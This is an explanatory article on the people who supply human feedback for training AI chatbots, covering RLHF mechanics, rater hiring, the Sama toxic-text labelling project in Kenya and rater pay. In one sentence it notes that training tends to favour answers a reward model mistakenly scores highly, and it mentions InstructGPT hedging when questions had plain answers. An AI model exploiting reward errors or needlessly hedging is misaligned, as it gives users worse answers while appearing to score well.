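# Who Provides Human Feedback for AI Alignment: Rater Incentives, Pay and the Ethics of Outsourced Annotation

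## Who gives the human feedback that AI models are trained on?

Human feedback is the judgments, corrections and sample answers that people supply to teach an AI model which responses are good. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next word in text taken mostly from the internet. After this first stage of training, the model writes fluently but does not reliably give useful, honest answers or refuse when it should. AI companies add these habits in later stages, for which they pay people to write, compare, label and criticise answers.

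Human feedback comes from raters, also commonly called annotators, labellers, data workers or crowdworkers. Most do not work for the developer. They usually work through a vendor, a firm that recruits, manages and pays them on the developer's behalf, either as their employer or as an online platform. Information about who the raters are is fairly precise for a handful of projects from 2021 and 2022, but much vaguer for the models people use now.

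### How a judgment enters the model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People's judgments train one model to score answers, and those scores then train the chatbot. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which often failed to do what users asked, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

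Their raters first wrote demonstrations, which were the answers the model ought to give to prompts such as a request for a short story about a bear at the beach. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The raters then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 other prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields a preference label, which records the answer the rater judged better.

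The preference labels train the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between these numbers and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater would pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so an unexpected choice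 shifts the scores more than an expected one.

Reward models can predict raters' choices quite accurately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Claude's developer Anthropic, compared such predictions with choices held back from training. Predicted and actual preference rates matched very closely for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. The predictions were slightly under-confident when harmlessness data was mixed in.

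No rater takes part in the last stage. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the demonstrations. Without a limit like this, training tends to favour answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 prompts. The choices of a few dozen people therefore guided training on a far larger number of answers, none of which they had read.

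Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model but still trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a preference label, unlike the label on a photograph of a cat, typically has no true answer. Two careful raters can disagree without either being wrong, which is a good part of why it matters who the raters are.

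### The kinds of work

Comparing answers is only one of the jobs. They differ a good deal in what they ask of a person.

| Work | What the rater produces | Disturbing material | Specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing demonstrations | A full answer for the model to imitate | Occasional | Depends on the prompt |
| Preference comparison | A choice or ranking among answers | Occasional | Increasingly |
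| Safety labelling | A mark on violent, sexual or hateful text or images, so that a filter can learn to detect them | Constant | Seldom |
| Adversarial testing ("red-teaming") | Prompts that draw harmful answers out of the model | Constant, and partly of the rater's own making | Ingenuity more than credentials |
| Writing grading criteria | A checklist that defines a good answer | Seldom | Usually |

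Sensitive material was occasional in the InstructGPT data, where raters marked 6.9% of the training prompts for comparisons and 0.9% of those for demonstrations as sensitive. Safety labellers, however, are exposed to disturbing material as a central part of their job. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers repeatedly asked people who were scoring text for toxicity how the task affected their well-being, compared with similar work without negative language. In their most negative replies, 30% said it affected them "much more" for the worse and 32% "a bit more". Using only the worst replies raises these figures, but together they still account for a majority. Image labelling can expose workers to more graphic material. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told the news agency AFP that the job meant zooming in on dead people's wounds to outline them, according to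 Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025).

In adversarial testing, Anthropic's raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two replies, so conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues warned raters that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

Developers use expert raters when an ordinary reader cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web, OpenAI used contractors who usually had at least an undergraduate degree, because the tasks were hard. Experts can also write grading criteria. A tax lawyer, for example, might list what a competent memo must contain, and developers can then check many answers against that list.

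### Who does it

Some raters are crowdworkers who pick up tasks on open platforms. The best known is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, which pays by the task. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, clients can also pay by the hour. Other raters are employees of outsourcing firms, such as the Kenyans who labelled toxic text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. A third and growing group consists of professionals whom vendors pay by the hour for their expertise.

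Developers' own staff also give feedback. They give less of it than other raters do, but it has more influence. They write the instructions, settle doubtful cases and produce the reference answers used to check other raters' work. For WebGPT, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves, had every rater do the same ones, and monitored how often the raters agreed with them.

Users also give feedback, unpaid, when they click buttons to approve or reject a chat product's answers. Developers can also use votes people have already cast on other sites. Chalkidis notes in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), an audit of developers' documentation, that Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Users also shape what raters judge, since OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the training prompts for which InstructGPT's raters ranked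 answers.

### The workforces of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates took a four-part screening test. The first two parts measured how often they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers. In the third, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6. The fourth part asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to judge sensitive speech about. This was a substitute for choosing people by background, which the law did not allow.

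Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). Most other nationalities, including Albanian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean, had one respondent each. Three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. About 53% gave their ethnicity as "Southeast Asian", which Chalkidis mistakenly reports as the share based in Southeast Asia. The survey had no option for South Asians, so some of the Bangladeshis probably ticked "Southeast Asian" too.

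OpenAI's contract raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so the data seldom show where a second rater would have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model reflected the preferences of the contractors and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and they did not claim that either group was the right source.

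At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues instead invited US-based MTurk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and kept those who wrote well, because they expected good writers to be good judges. Together with hires from Upwork, these workers formed a core group of around 30, alongside a looser pool that mainly did adversarial testing. The researchers had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and thought the quality was considerably lower, but they based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study.

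The researchers did not test whether raters agreed with them before accepting them. When they measured agreement later, it was only about 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The finished dataset held around 160,000 comparisons. If the 20 busiest raters made 80% of them, as they did early on, each made about 6,500 on average.

The two ways of hiring imply different roles for raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide because they represent the public. OpenAI's screening suits the first role, since it selected people who already agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's approach is closer to the second, since it mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped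 for the wisdom of the crowd. Neither group could fill the third role, which Coyne says requires a random or representative sample.

Other projects of the period also relied heavily on a few people. The top five of WebGPT's 56 contractors provided around half of its data. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 Americans, 307 through MTurk, and about 50 of the 324 made roughly 80% of the attacks. So even when a developer gives a headcount, it overstates how many people shaped the result. A table of demographics can mislead in the same way, because it counts someone who did ten tasks the same as someone who did thousands.

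### The move to professionals

The data-labelling industry had grown by 2025. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries for a book, found that data labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and that most live in low-wage countries, although AFP reported that the industry was expanding into America and Europe. Casilli studied all kinds of data work, including labelling street scenes for self-driving cars, so his findings are good evidence about the industry as a whole but weaker evidence about the people who compare chatbot answers.

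Among that second group, demand has shifted towards people with credentials. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that doctors, lawyers and engineers were selling their expertise to AI developers through vendors such as Mercor and Handshake AI. Experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) described the new recruits as laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, people adding evening work to a full-time job, and people with recent advanced degrees who could not find full-time jobs.

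The shift happened partly for a technical reason. Models can improve at programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes how developers set out to create such tests by paying professionals to write down, in detail, what counts as doing a job well. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment site for engineers and changed its business when developers kept asking it for experts. It says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

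One of its recruits, whom the feature calls Katya, had lost work in content marketing to AI. An automated interviewer questioned her by video. After signing a contract, she joined several hundred people on a project already under way. They made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours. This work combines demonstration writing with criteria writing and is much more involved than choosing the better of two replies.

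### What developer, vendor and rater can each see

Katya never learned whose model she was training. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody explained what the project was for. It stopped two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Her next assignment was to assess real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She did not know which company had collected these conversations.

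Raters in 2022 also knew little about how their work would be used. Anthropic's instructions for adversarial testing described the project as confidential, and OpenAI's InstructGPT raters could not see the setting in which a prompt or answer would appear. But both companies' raters could talk to the researchers in a shared chat channel, where they exchanged useful information. When Anthropic began using a slower model, raters paid by the task pointed out that each task took longer, and the company raised the rate.

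When a developer hires labellers through a vendor, the vendor handles much of the contact with them. OpenAI used this arrangement as early as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted labellers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and slipped these into its freelancers' work to estimate how reliable each freelancer was. Items like these, with a known or near-certain answer, are called golden questions. OpenAI received the labels and could compare a sample with its own judgments.

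The vendor therefore knows the most about the workforce. It knows who the customer and the raters are, and it may know how the raters spend each minute. Mercor, for example, required a background check of Katya and monitoring software on her computer. But the vendor does not ordinarily see how the labels affect the finished model. The developer sees only their combined effect. Liu and colleagues describe a model's performance as a delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's effort, because training mixes the work of many people and developers then test the result on dozens of measures at once.

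A developer who buys finished labels through several vendors would probably find it harder to trace a model's faults to the instructions its raters followed. InstructGPT tended to hedge when a question had a plain answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their own instruction to reward humility about uncertain claims. They could suspect this because they had written the instructions and answered raters' questions about them.

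### What developers do not disclose

The public sees less than any of the three. Chalkidis checked the documentation published up to August 2025 for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) against ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. Nearly all the full answers date from 2022 and 2023. From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI's documents add nothing on the subject. Meta described the tests candidates took for Llama 2, but not the candidates' number or background, and by Llama 4 it mentioned only data "from our vendors". The documents for Gemma and Qwen contain nothing on hiring. Anthropic states that it works with several "data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers, but the passages Chalkidis quotes do not name the platforms.

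Chalkidis considers some fairly innocent explanations, alongside commercial secrecy, for how little developers report. Developers may have little new to say about a familiar method, their attention has moved to reasoning and other abilities, and models now make many of the judgments that people used to make. The last explanation would matter most, since developers that no longer use raters would have nothing to disclose about them. But it can't fully explain the lack of detail, because Mercor alone reports 30,000 professionals working each week. Still, some of the most recent documents leave it unclear whether any human-collected data was used to train the model, let alone how many people supplied it, which countries they were in, or what instructions they received.

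Of the six families, only Claude has a public set of preference data, the one from 2022. Meta included those comparisons in the training data for Llama 2's reward models, so the choices of a few dozen Americans on MTurk and Upwork helped shape Meta's chatbot too.

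## What happened when Kenyan workers labelled toxic text for OpenAI?

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI bought its early safety labels comes from an investigation by Billy Perrigo, which TIME published on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. It covered a project in Nairobi, Kenya, where workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a take-home wage of $2 an hour or less. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco vendor that had staff in Kenya, Uganda and India and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company.

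Perrigo had hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project and spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. He learned that OpenAI was a client after publishing an earlier story on Sama's work for Facebook, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), and was already reporting the new story when ChatGPT came out. The documents are strong evidence about contracts, rates and dates, but four interviews are weaker evidence about the experiences of some three dozen people. Later accounts from named workers support much of this.

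### What the labels were for

GPT-3 was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from text scraped off the internet. There was far too much of that text to clean by hand, so OpenAI set out to build a tool to detect toxic text, as Facebook and other social media companies had already done for hate speech. OpenAI confirmed to TIME that the Kenyan workers contributed to such a tool, which was eventually built into ChatGPT, and that their work also helped to remove toxic material from training data.

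The Kenyan workers did safety labelling, not RLHF, although TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* describes it as RLHF. They read one passage at a time and assigned it to a category. For sexual content, the options included child sexual abuse, erotic content, illegal content and non-sexual content. The labels were used to train a separate program to detect toxic text, whereas the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT shaped how the model itself replied.

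Workers still had to use judgment to apply the categories. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if it began with a rape and later described the victim as responding willingly. The document Perrigo saw contains the question but no reply.

Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text. Some came from the internet and others from AI systems, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast based on Karen Hao's interviews in Kenya. Hao later explained in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that OpenAI had prompted its own models to imagine the worst content on the internet, to make the examples more varied. The workers knew none of this, and at first they did not know that the client was OpenAI.

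Some of the workers had come from much milder work. Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the project, had been labelling laser scans of streets for self-driving cars, and Bill Mulinya's team had been marking traffic signs and trees in photographs. The filter they helped build worked mainly in English. Hao pointed out in 2023 that people using ChatGPT in Swahili could expect to see more of the content the workers had tried to keep out.

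In the interview with Columbia Journalism Review, Perrigo said OpenAI was right to try to build protections like the filter, but he criticised how the work was handled at Sama.

### Where the $12.50 went

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided around three dozen workers into three teams to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, with one team for each subject. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work.

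Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior grade. Three employees said an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $170. Sama added a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and paid commission for accuracy and speed. TIME calculated that an agent took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 by exceeding every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour.

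The workers' share of the hourly rate is therefore:

- at the bottom, 1.32 / 12.50 = 10.6%
- at the top, 2.00 / 12.50 = 16%

These shares slightly understate what Sama spent on wages because they exclude the tax on those wages. Sama said the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the quality analysts and team leaders assigned to the project. How much was left as profit is unknown.

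Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. An agent who took home $1.32 an hour earned 13% less than that, even with the bonus for explicit content. The true gap may be smaller, because the $1.32 is after tax and minimum wages are normally stated before tax. The bonus made up $70 of an agent's basic $240 a month, or 29%. Without it, the agent would have earned a little over 90 cents an hour.

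The contracts were small for the number of people involved. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, or about 49 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 workers. Sama cancelled early, and OpenAI later said the contracts were worth about $150,000, enough for 37 shifts each. The project lasted four or five months, so either many workers spent only part of their time on it, or Sama did not bill OpenAI for every hour. If OpenAI paid the whole $150,000 at the hourly rate, the labellers together received between $16,000 and $24,000 for the project. By January 2023, about ten months after the labelling ended, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion.

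### What the workers and the companies dispute

Both companies replied to TIME before publication, and their accounts differ from the workers' on several points.

| | Workers and documents, in TIME | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | It set no productivity targets |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama was responsible for pay |
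| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | Sama was responsible for care, and OpenAI understood that it offered individual counselling |

A worker has about two minutes for each passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight at 70. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. A thousand words take roughly four minutes to read, so the higher quota was feasible only if most passages were short. They may have been at first, since The Wall Street Journal reported that early passages were no more than two sentences long and later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. Both figures could therefore be true of different months, although neither side has offered that explanation. *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* (Wangari, 2024) reports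 a still higher figure that Mathenge gave later, 250 to 350 pages a day. More than two years had passed by then, and a "page" may not be the same thing as a passage.

Sama's own pay figures are hard to reconcile. After the story appeared, Sama told the news site Quartz that it paid between $210 and $323 a month, a statement repeated in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). An agent's $240 falls within that range, so the company and the workers roughly agree on monthly pay. But $323 spread over twenty nine-hour shifts is $1.79 an hour. A worker who took home $3.74 an hour, the top of Sama's hourly range, would have made about $670 a month. That rate probably describes more senior staff, but Sama declined to tell TIME which jobs it had in mind. Mathenge told TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less, which is close to the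 basic salary without the bonus. TIME's figures are the most reliable for the junior labellers, since Perrigo had seen payslips.

Sama also told Quartz that its pay was well above a living wage. Fairwork (2023), a research project that rates employers on working conditions, gives some reason to doubt this. Its first findings at Sama included unpaid overtime, short-term contracts and a "culture of fear". Sama then made 24 changes, including guaranteeing its workers a living wage, which suggests that it had not guaranteed one before. However, Fairwork assessed the whole company, not the OpenAI teams in particular.

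Later testimony supports the complaint that counselling was poor, but not the complaint that workers received none. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on the sexual content team, told The Wall Street Journal that after a full day of reading such texts, a counsellor would ask him how his day had been and what his plans were. Mathenge described similar sessions and doubted that the counsellor was qualified. A Sama spokeswoman said that the company's leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological impact, and that workers also had prayer and meditation rooms. But Sama must have foreseen some risk, because it was paying a monthly bonus for work on the explicit content.

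All four people TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Okinyi has said that he withdrew from his wife and stepdaughter and that his wife left him. His colleague Alex Kairu, who labelled violent text, said he had nightmares and became afraid of crowds. Neither man's account includes a medical assessment.

In its defence, OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content, and that specially trained staff would handle sensitive material. It told The Wall Street Journal that it was unaware how small a fraction of the fee reached the workers, and told TheWrap that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. That last claim is hard to take literally, because OpenAI was paying a company with offices, managers and quality checkers, and had no reason to expect the whole fee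 to become wages. It seems more likely that OpenAI never asked how much of the fee did. It had chosen Sama partly for its "commitment to good practices", and may have relied on that reputation instead of checking.

### The images and the cancellation

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images. OpenAI, which also makes image generators, told TIME that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer, but did not otherwise explain what it wanted the images for. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under "C4", OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse.

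Sama said that its agreement with OpenAI had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" after the work had begun. Sama's East Africa team raised concerns, and the company stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its other work for OpenAI. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting.

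OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 images. It first confirmed to TIME that it had received 1,400 images that included C4 material, but in a second statement said it could not confirm this because it had not opened the files. It may have been repeating the codes on the invoice the first time. Who was at fault depends on the wording of the additional instructions, but TIME quotes only Sama's description of them.

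In late February, human resources staff gave Sama's workers another reason for the cancellation, saying the company did not want to expose them to such content again. But four employees said their managers had blamed bad publicity. On 14 February, TIME had published Perrigo's earlier story, which described how Sama's Facebook moderators watched executions, rape and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."

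Sama has since repeated a version of the first explanation. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had cancelled because of a dispute with OpenAI over a related project, presumably the images. Gonzalez said in TechTarget's *Sama responds to AI data labeling criticism* that the work "went beyond the boundaries of work that we were comfortable doing". OpenAI gave TheWrap yet another account, saying that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions and that Sama had replied that it was leaving content moderation. Sama did not announce that decision until January 2023, so the exchange may have happened long after the project ended.

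Concern for the workers is the least convincing of these explanations, at least on its own, because Sama kept moderating for Facebook for another year. The dispute over the images and the bad publicity are both plausible, and they happened in the same month. Gonzalez's message came so soon after the Facebook story that the publicity probably contributed. We can't say more without knowing whether the Nairobi staff complained about the images before or after 14 February, and TIME doesn't give a date for the complaint.

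Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. This spared the workers further harm, but some lost their jobs, and most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, losing over a quarter of their basic pay. One worker recalled telling the human resources staff that the work had been "a way to provide for our families". In January 2023, Sama withdrew from all sensitive content and declined to renew a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, which led to the loss of about 200 more jobs in the city.

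### The petition and later testimony

In July 2023 four of the former workers, Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate. They said that their temporary contracts had not adequately described the job, that they had received no psychosocial support, and that they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, insomnia and other illnesses. Their demands, as Musau (2023), in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, reported them, went well beyond their own case:

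- an inquiry into Sama and the other companies in Kenya that do such work for foreign technology firms
- an examination of the Ministry of Labour's role in protecting young workers
- the withdrawal of licences from companies that contribute to exploitation
- a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and protect the people who do it
- recognition of harmful content as an occupational hazard

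Some of the petition's claims are stronger than what the same men told reporters. Okinyi and Mathenge had complained that the counselling was poor, not that they had received none. The petitioners also said that the sudden end of the contract had sent home workers who were already ill. That was true of some, but Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya moved to other work at Sama and stayed until late 2022.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that this was "challenging work" and called the annotators' efforts "immensely valuable", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. The company said such work must be done "humanely and willingly", and that it therefore shares its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. It did not address the specific claims about illness and missing support.

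The petitioners wanted tighter rules while some Kenyan politicians were eager to attract more outsourcing. In April 2024 members of the National Assembly's communications committee toured Sama's Nairobi office. Adar (2024) reported in *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity* that the chairman said the committee was impressed by Sama's data labelling and promised to work for laws that would help such firms expand across the country. Sama had given up content moderation by then, so the committee was praising work such as labelling images for carmakers. A month after the visit, Wangari reported that the petition had been filed, but gave no outcome.

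By this time Sama was playing down its part, telling Wangari that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". That does not fit the text labelling, for which Sama had three contracts and delivered labels until March 2022, though it may fairly describe the image collection. OpenAI had already confirmed that the text labelling went into ChatGPT's filter. Gonzalez offered a broader defence to TechTarget. She said that people could take or leave such work if jobs were plentiful, but that they are not, and that those who face the greatest barriers to employment need a way into the digital economy.

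The case reached a much larger audience in November 2024, when the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast CBS News' *Training AI takes heavy toll on Kenyans working for $2 an hour*. Its reporters had seen documents showing that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, which supports TIME's figure. Naftali Wambalo, one of three former Sama workers interviewed, said the pay was $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax. Sama said it had paid a fair wage for the region, and OpenAI and Meta both said they were committed to safe conditions, fair wages and access to counselling.

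The programme is less useful as evidence about the text project. Its written version, CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, says that Sama hired for both Meta and OpenAI, but not that any of the three worked on OpenAI's text teams. Wambalo described looking at killings and sexual abuse in material from social media, and he and his colleague Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan are among about 200 people suing Meta and Sama. The best witnesses to the labelling for ChatGPT's filter are still the four anonymous employees TIME interviewed and the workers, including the petitioners, who later described the project under their own names.

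## How much are raters paid, and why do rates differ so widely?

In 2025 and 2026, pay for training AI models ranged from about $1 an hour for general labelling in Kenya to an advertised $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers. Rates are hard to compare because published figures measure different things. An advertised rate is what a vendor offers, whether or not anyone gets the work. A contractual rate is what the vendor has agreed to pay for each hour it counts as work. Earnings are what the rater receives over a week or a month, and take-home pay is what remains after tax.

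### Current rates

The best recent figures for Kenya come from WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, surveyed 57 people. The association reached them through its own channels, according to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*. At the time, Meta was leaving the country and more than 1,000 workers were losing their jobs. Most respondents had a degree, and their average age was about 27. Men earned more than women over the month, but the averages don't account for hours, and some men reported 229 paid hours.

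The fullest source on ordinary raters in the United States is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's 2025 survey, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Adverts are easier to count. AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, collects vendors' listings every hour, and its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives the median advertised rate. One of its listings, *Data Annotator at micro1*, shows what a vendor offers for general work open to people in most countries. Contractual rates seldom become public, but Futurism's *Short Changed* reported them for two similar projects at Mercor.

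| Raters | Pay | Kind of figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, all data work | Women KSh 21,850 a month (about $169), men KSh 26,107 ($202) | Reported earnings | 57 volunteers, WageIndicator, 2026 |
| Colombia, short online tasks | 5 to 25 cents a task | Reported earnings | One worker, Dawn, 2025 |
| Most countries, general labelling | $6 to $10 an hour | Advertised | One listing, AITraining.jobs |
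| US, mostly general rating | Median $15 an hour | Reported wage | 137 volunteers, AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 |
| Mercor, two similar projects | $21 an hour, then $16 | Contractual | Futurism, 2025 |
| Outlier's experts in biology, Malay or coding | $30 to $50 an hour | Advertised | Listings, Dawn, 2025 |
| All kinds, all countries | Median $50 an hour | Advertised | 3,262 rates, AITraining.jobs, December 2026 |
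| Professionals | Up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for physicists, $400 for civil rights lawyers | Advertised | Listings, PYMNTS, October 2026 |

The Kenyan averages come to roughly $8 or $9 per working day, but some labellers may earn much less. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reported from Nairobi that labellers often earn just a few dollars a day.

The median advert offers more than three times what the median American in the survey earned. This is partly because each advert counts once, so a listing for one physicist weighs as much as a listing for a thousand generalists. Experts are also harder to find, so their vacancies probably stay open longer.

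A high rate does not guarantee a high income either. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) puts Mercor's average rate at $110 an hour. If both figures are right, the average contractor gets a little over one paid hour a day. This is only a rough estimate, because the EconoTimes article is a weak source and doesn't explain how the average was calculated. Still, it is consistent with the fact that many professionals do this work on top of another job.

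### The survey of American raters

Between April and July 2025, the campaign group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. It was open to adults in the US who had done data work for AI in the previous six months. On the form, titled *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the two groups told people that the results would inform policy ideas and help worker organisations build power.

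The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply these to get $22,620 a year, which assumes 52 weeks of work and leaves out other income, though 55% of respondents had at least one more job. Part-time employees had a median of $14.60 an hour and full-time employees $21. Independent contractors had a median of $20.50, but American contractors also pay the employer's share of payroll tax, so their rate is equivalent to about $19 for an employee.

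Benefits were limited. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 25% relied on public assistance, mainly for food or medical care. At GlobalLogic, a vendor that supplies raters to Google, workers hired through subcontractors often got no paid holiday, and those classed as contractors got no sick pay either.

A sample like this can show that a problem exists and how it comes about. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, and people at different companies independently described unpaid tests and tasks that expired before they could finish. But the sample wasn't random, so it can't show what share of American raters earn $15. People with a grievance were more likely to hear of a union's survey and to answer it, so the reported conditions are probably worse than is typical. Many respondents worked for Telus and GlobalLogic, on Google's products, and some rated search results or moderated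 content instead of training chatbots. Figures for the smaller groups are especially uncertain. The contractors' median, for example, is based on 21 people.

### Effective hourly pay

Effective hourly pay is total pay divided by all the hours the work takes, including unpaid ones. A rater paid $20 an hour for 30 hours receives $600. If she also spends 10 unpaid hours training, waiting or doing tasks that the vendor rejects, her effective pay is $600 / 40 hours = $15 an hour.

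Waiting is the most common cause of such losses in the American survey. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week would reduce effective pay from $15 an hour to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Twenty-two respondents had worked out their effective pay, and 16 of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

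In Kenya, women in WageIndicator's survey did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. Scale AI, which owns the platforms Outlier and Remotasks, told AFP that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates, as Dawn reported. Even if a vendor pays the minimum wage for every hour it counts, unpaid hours can bring a worker's average hourly pay for the week below the minimum.

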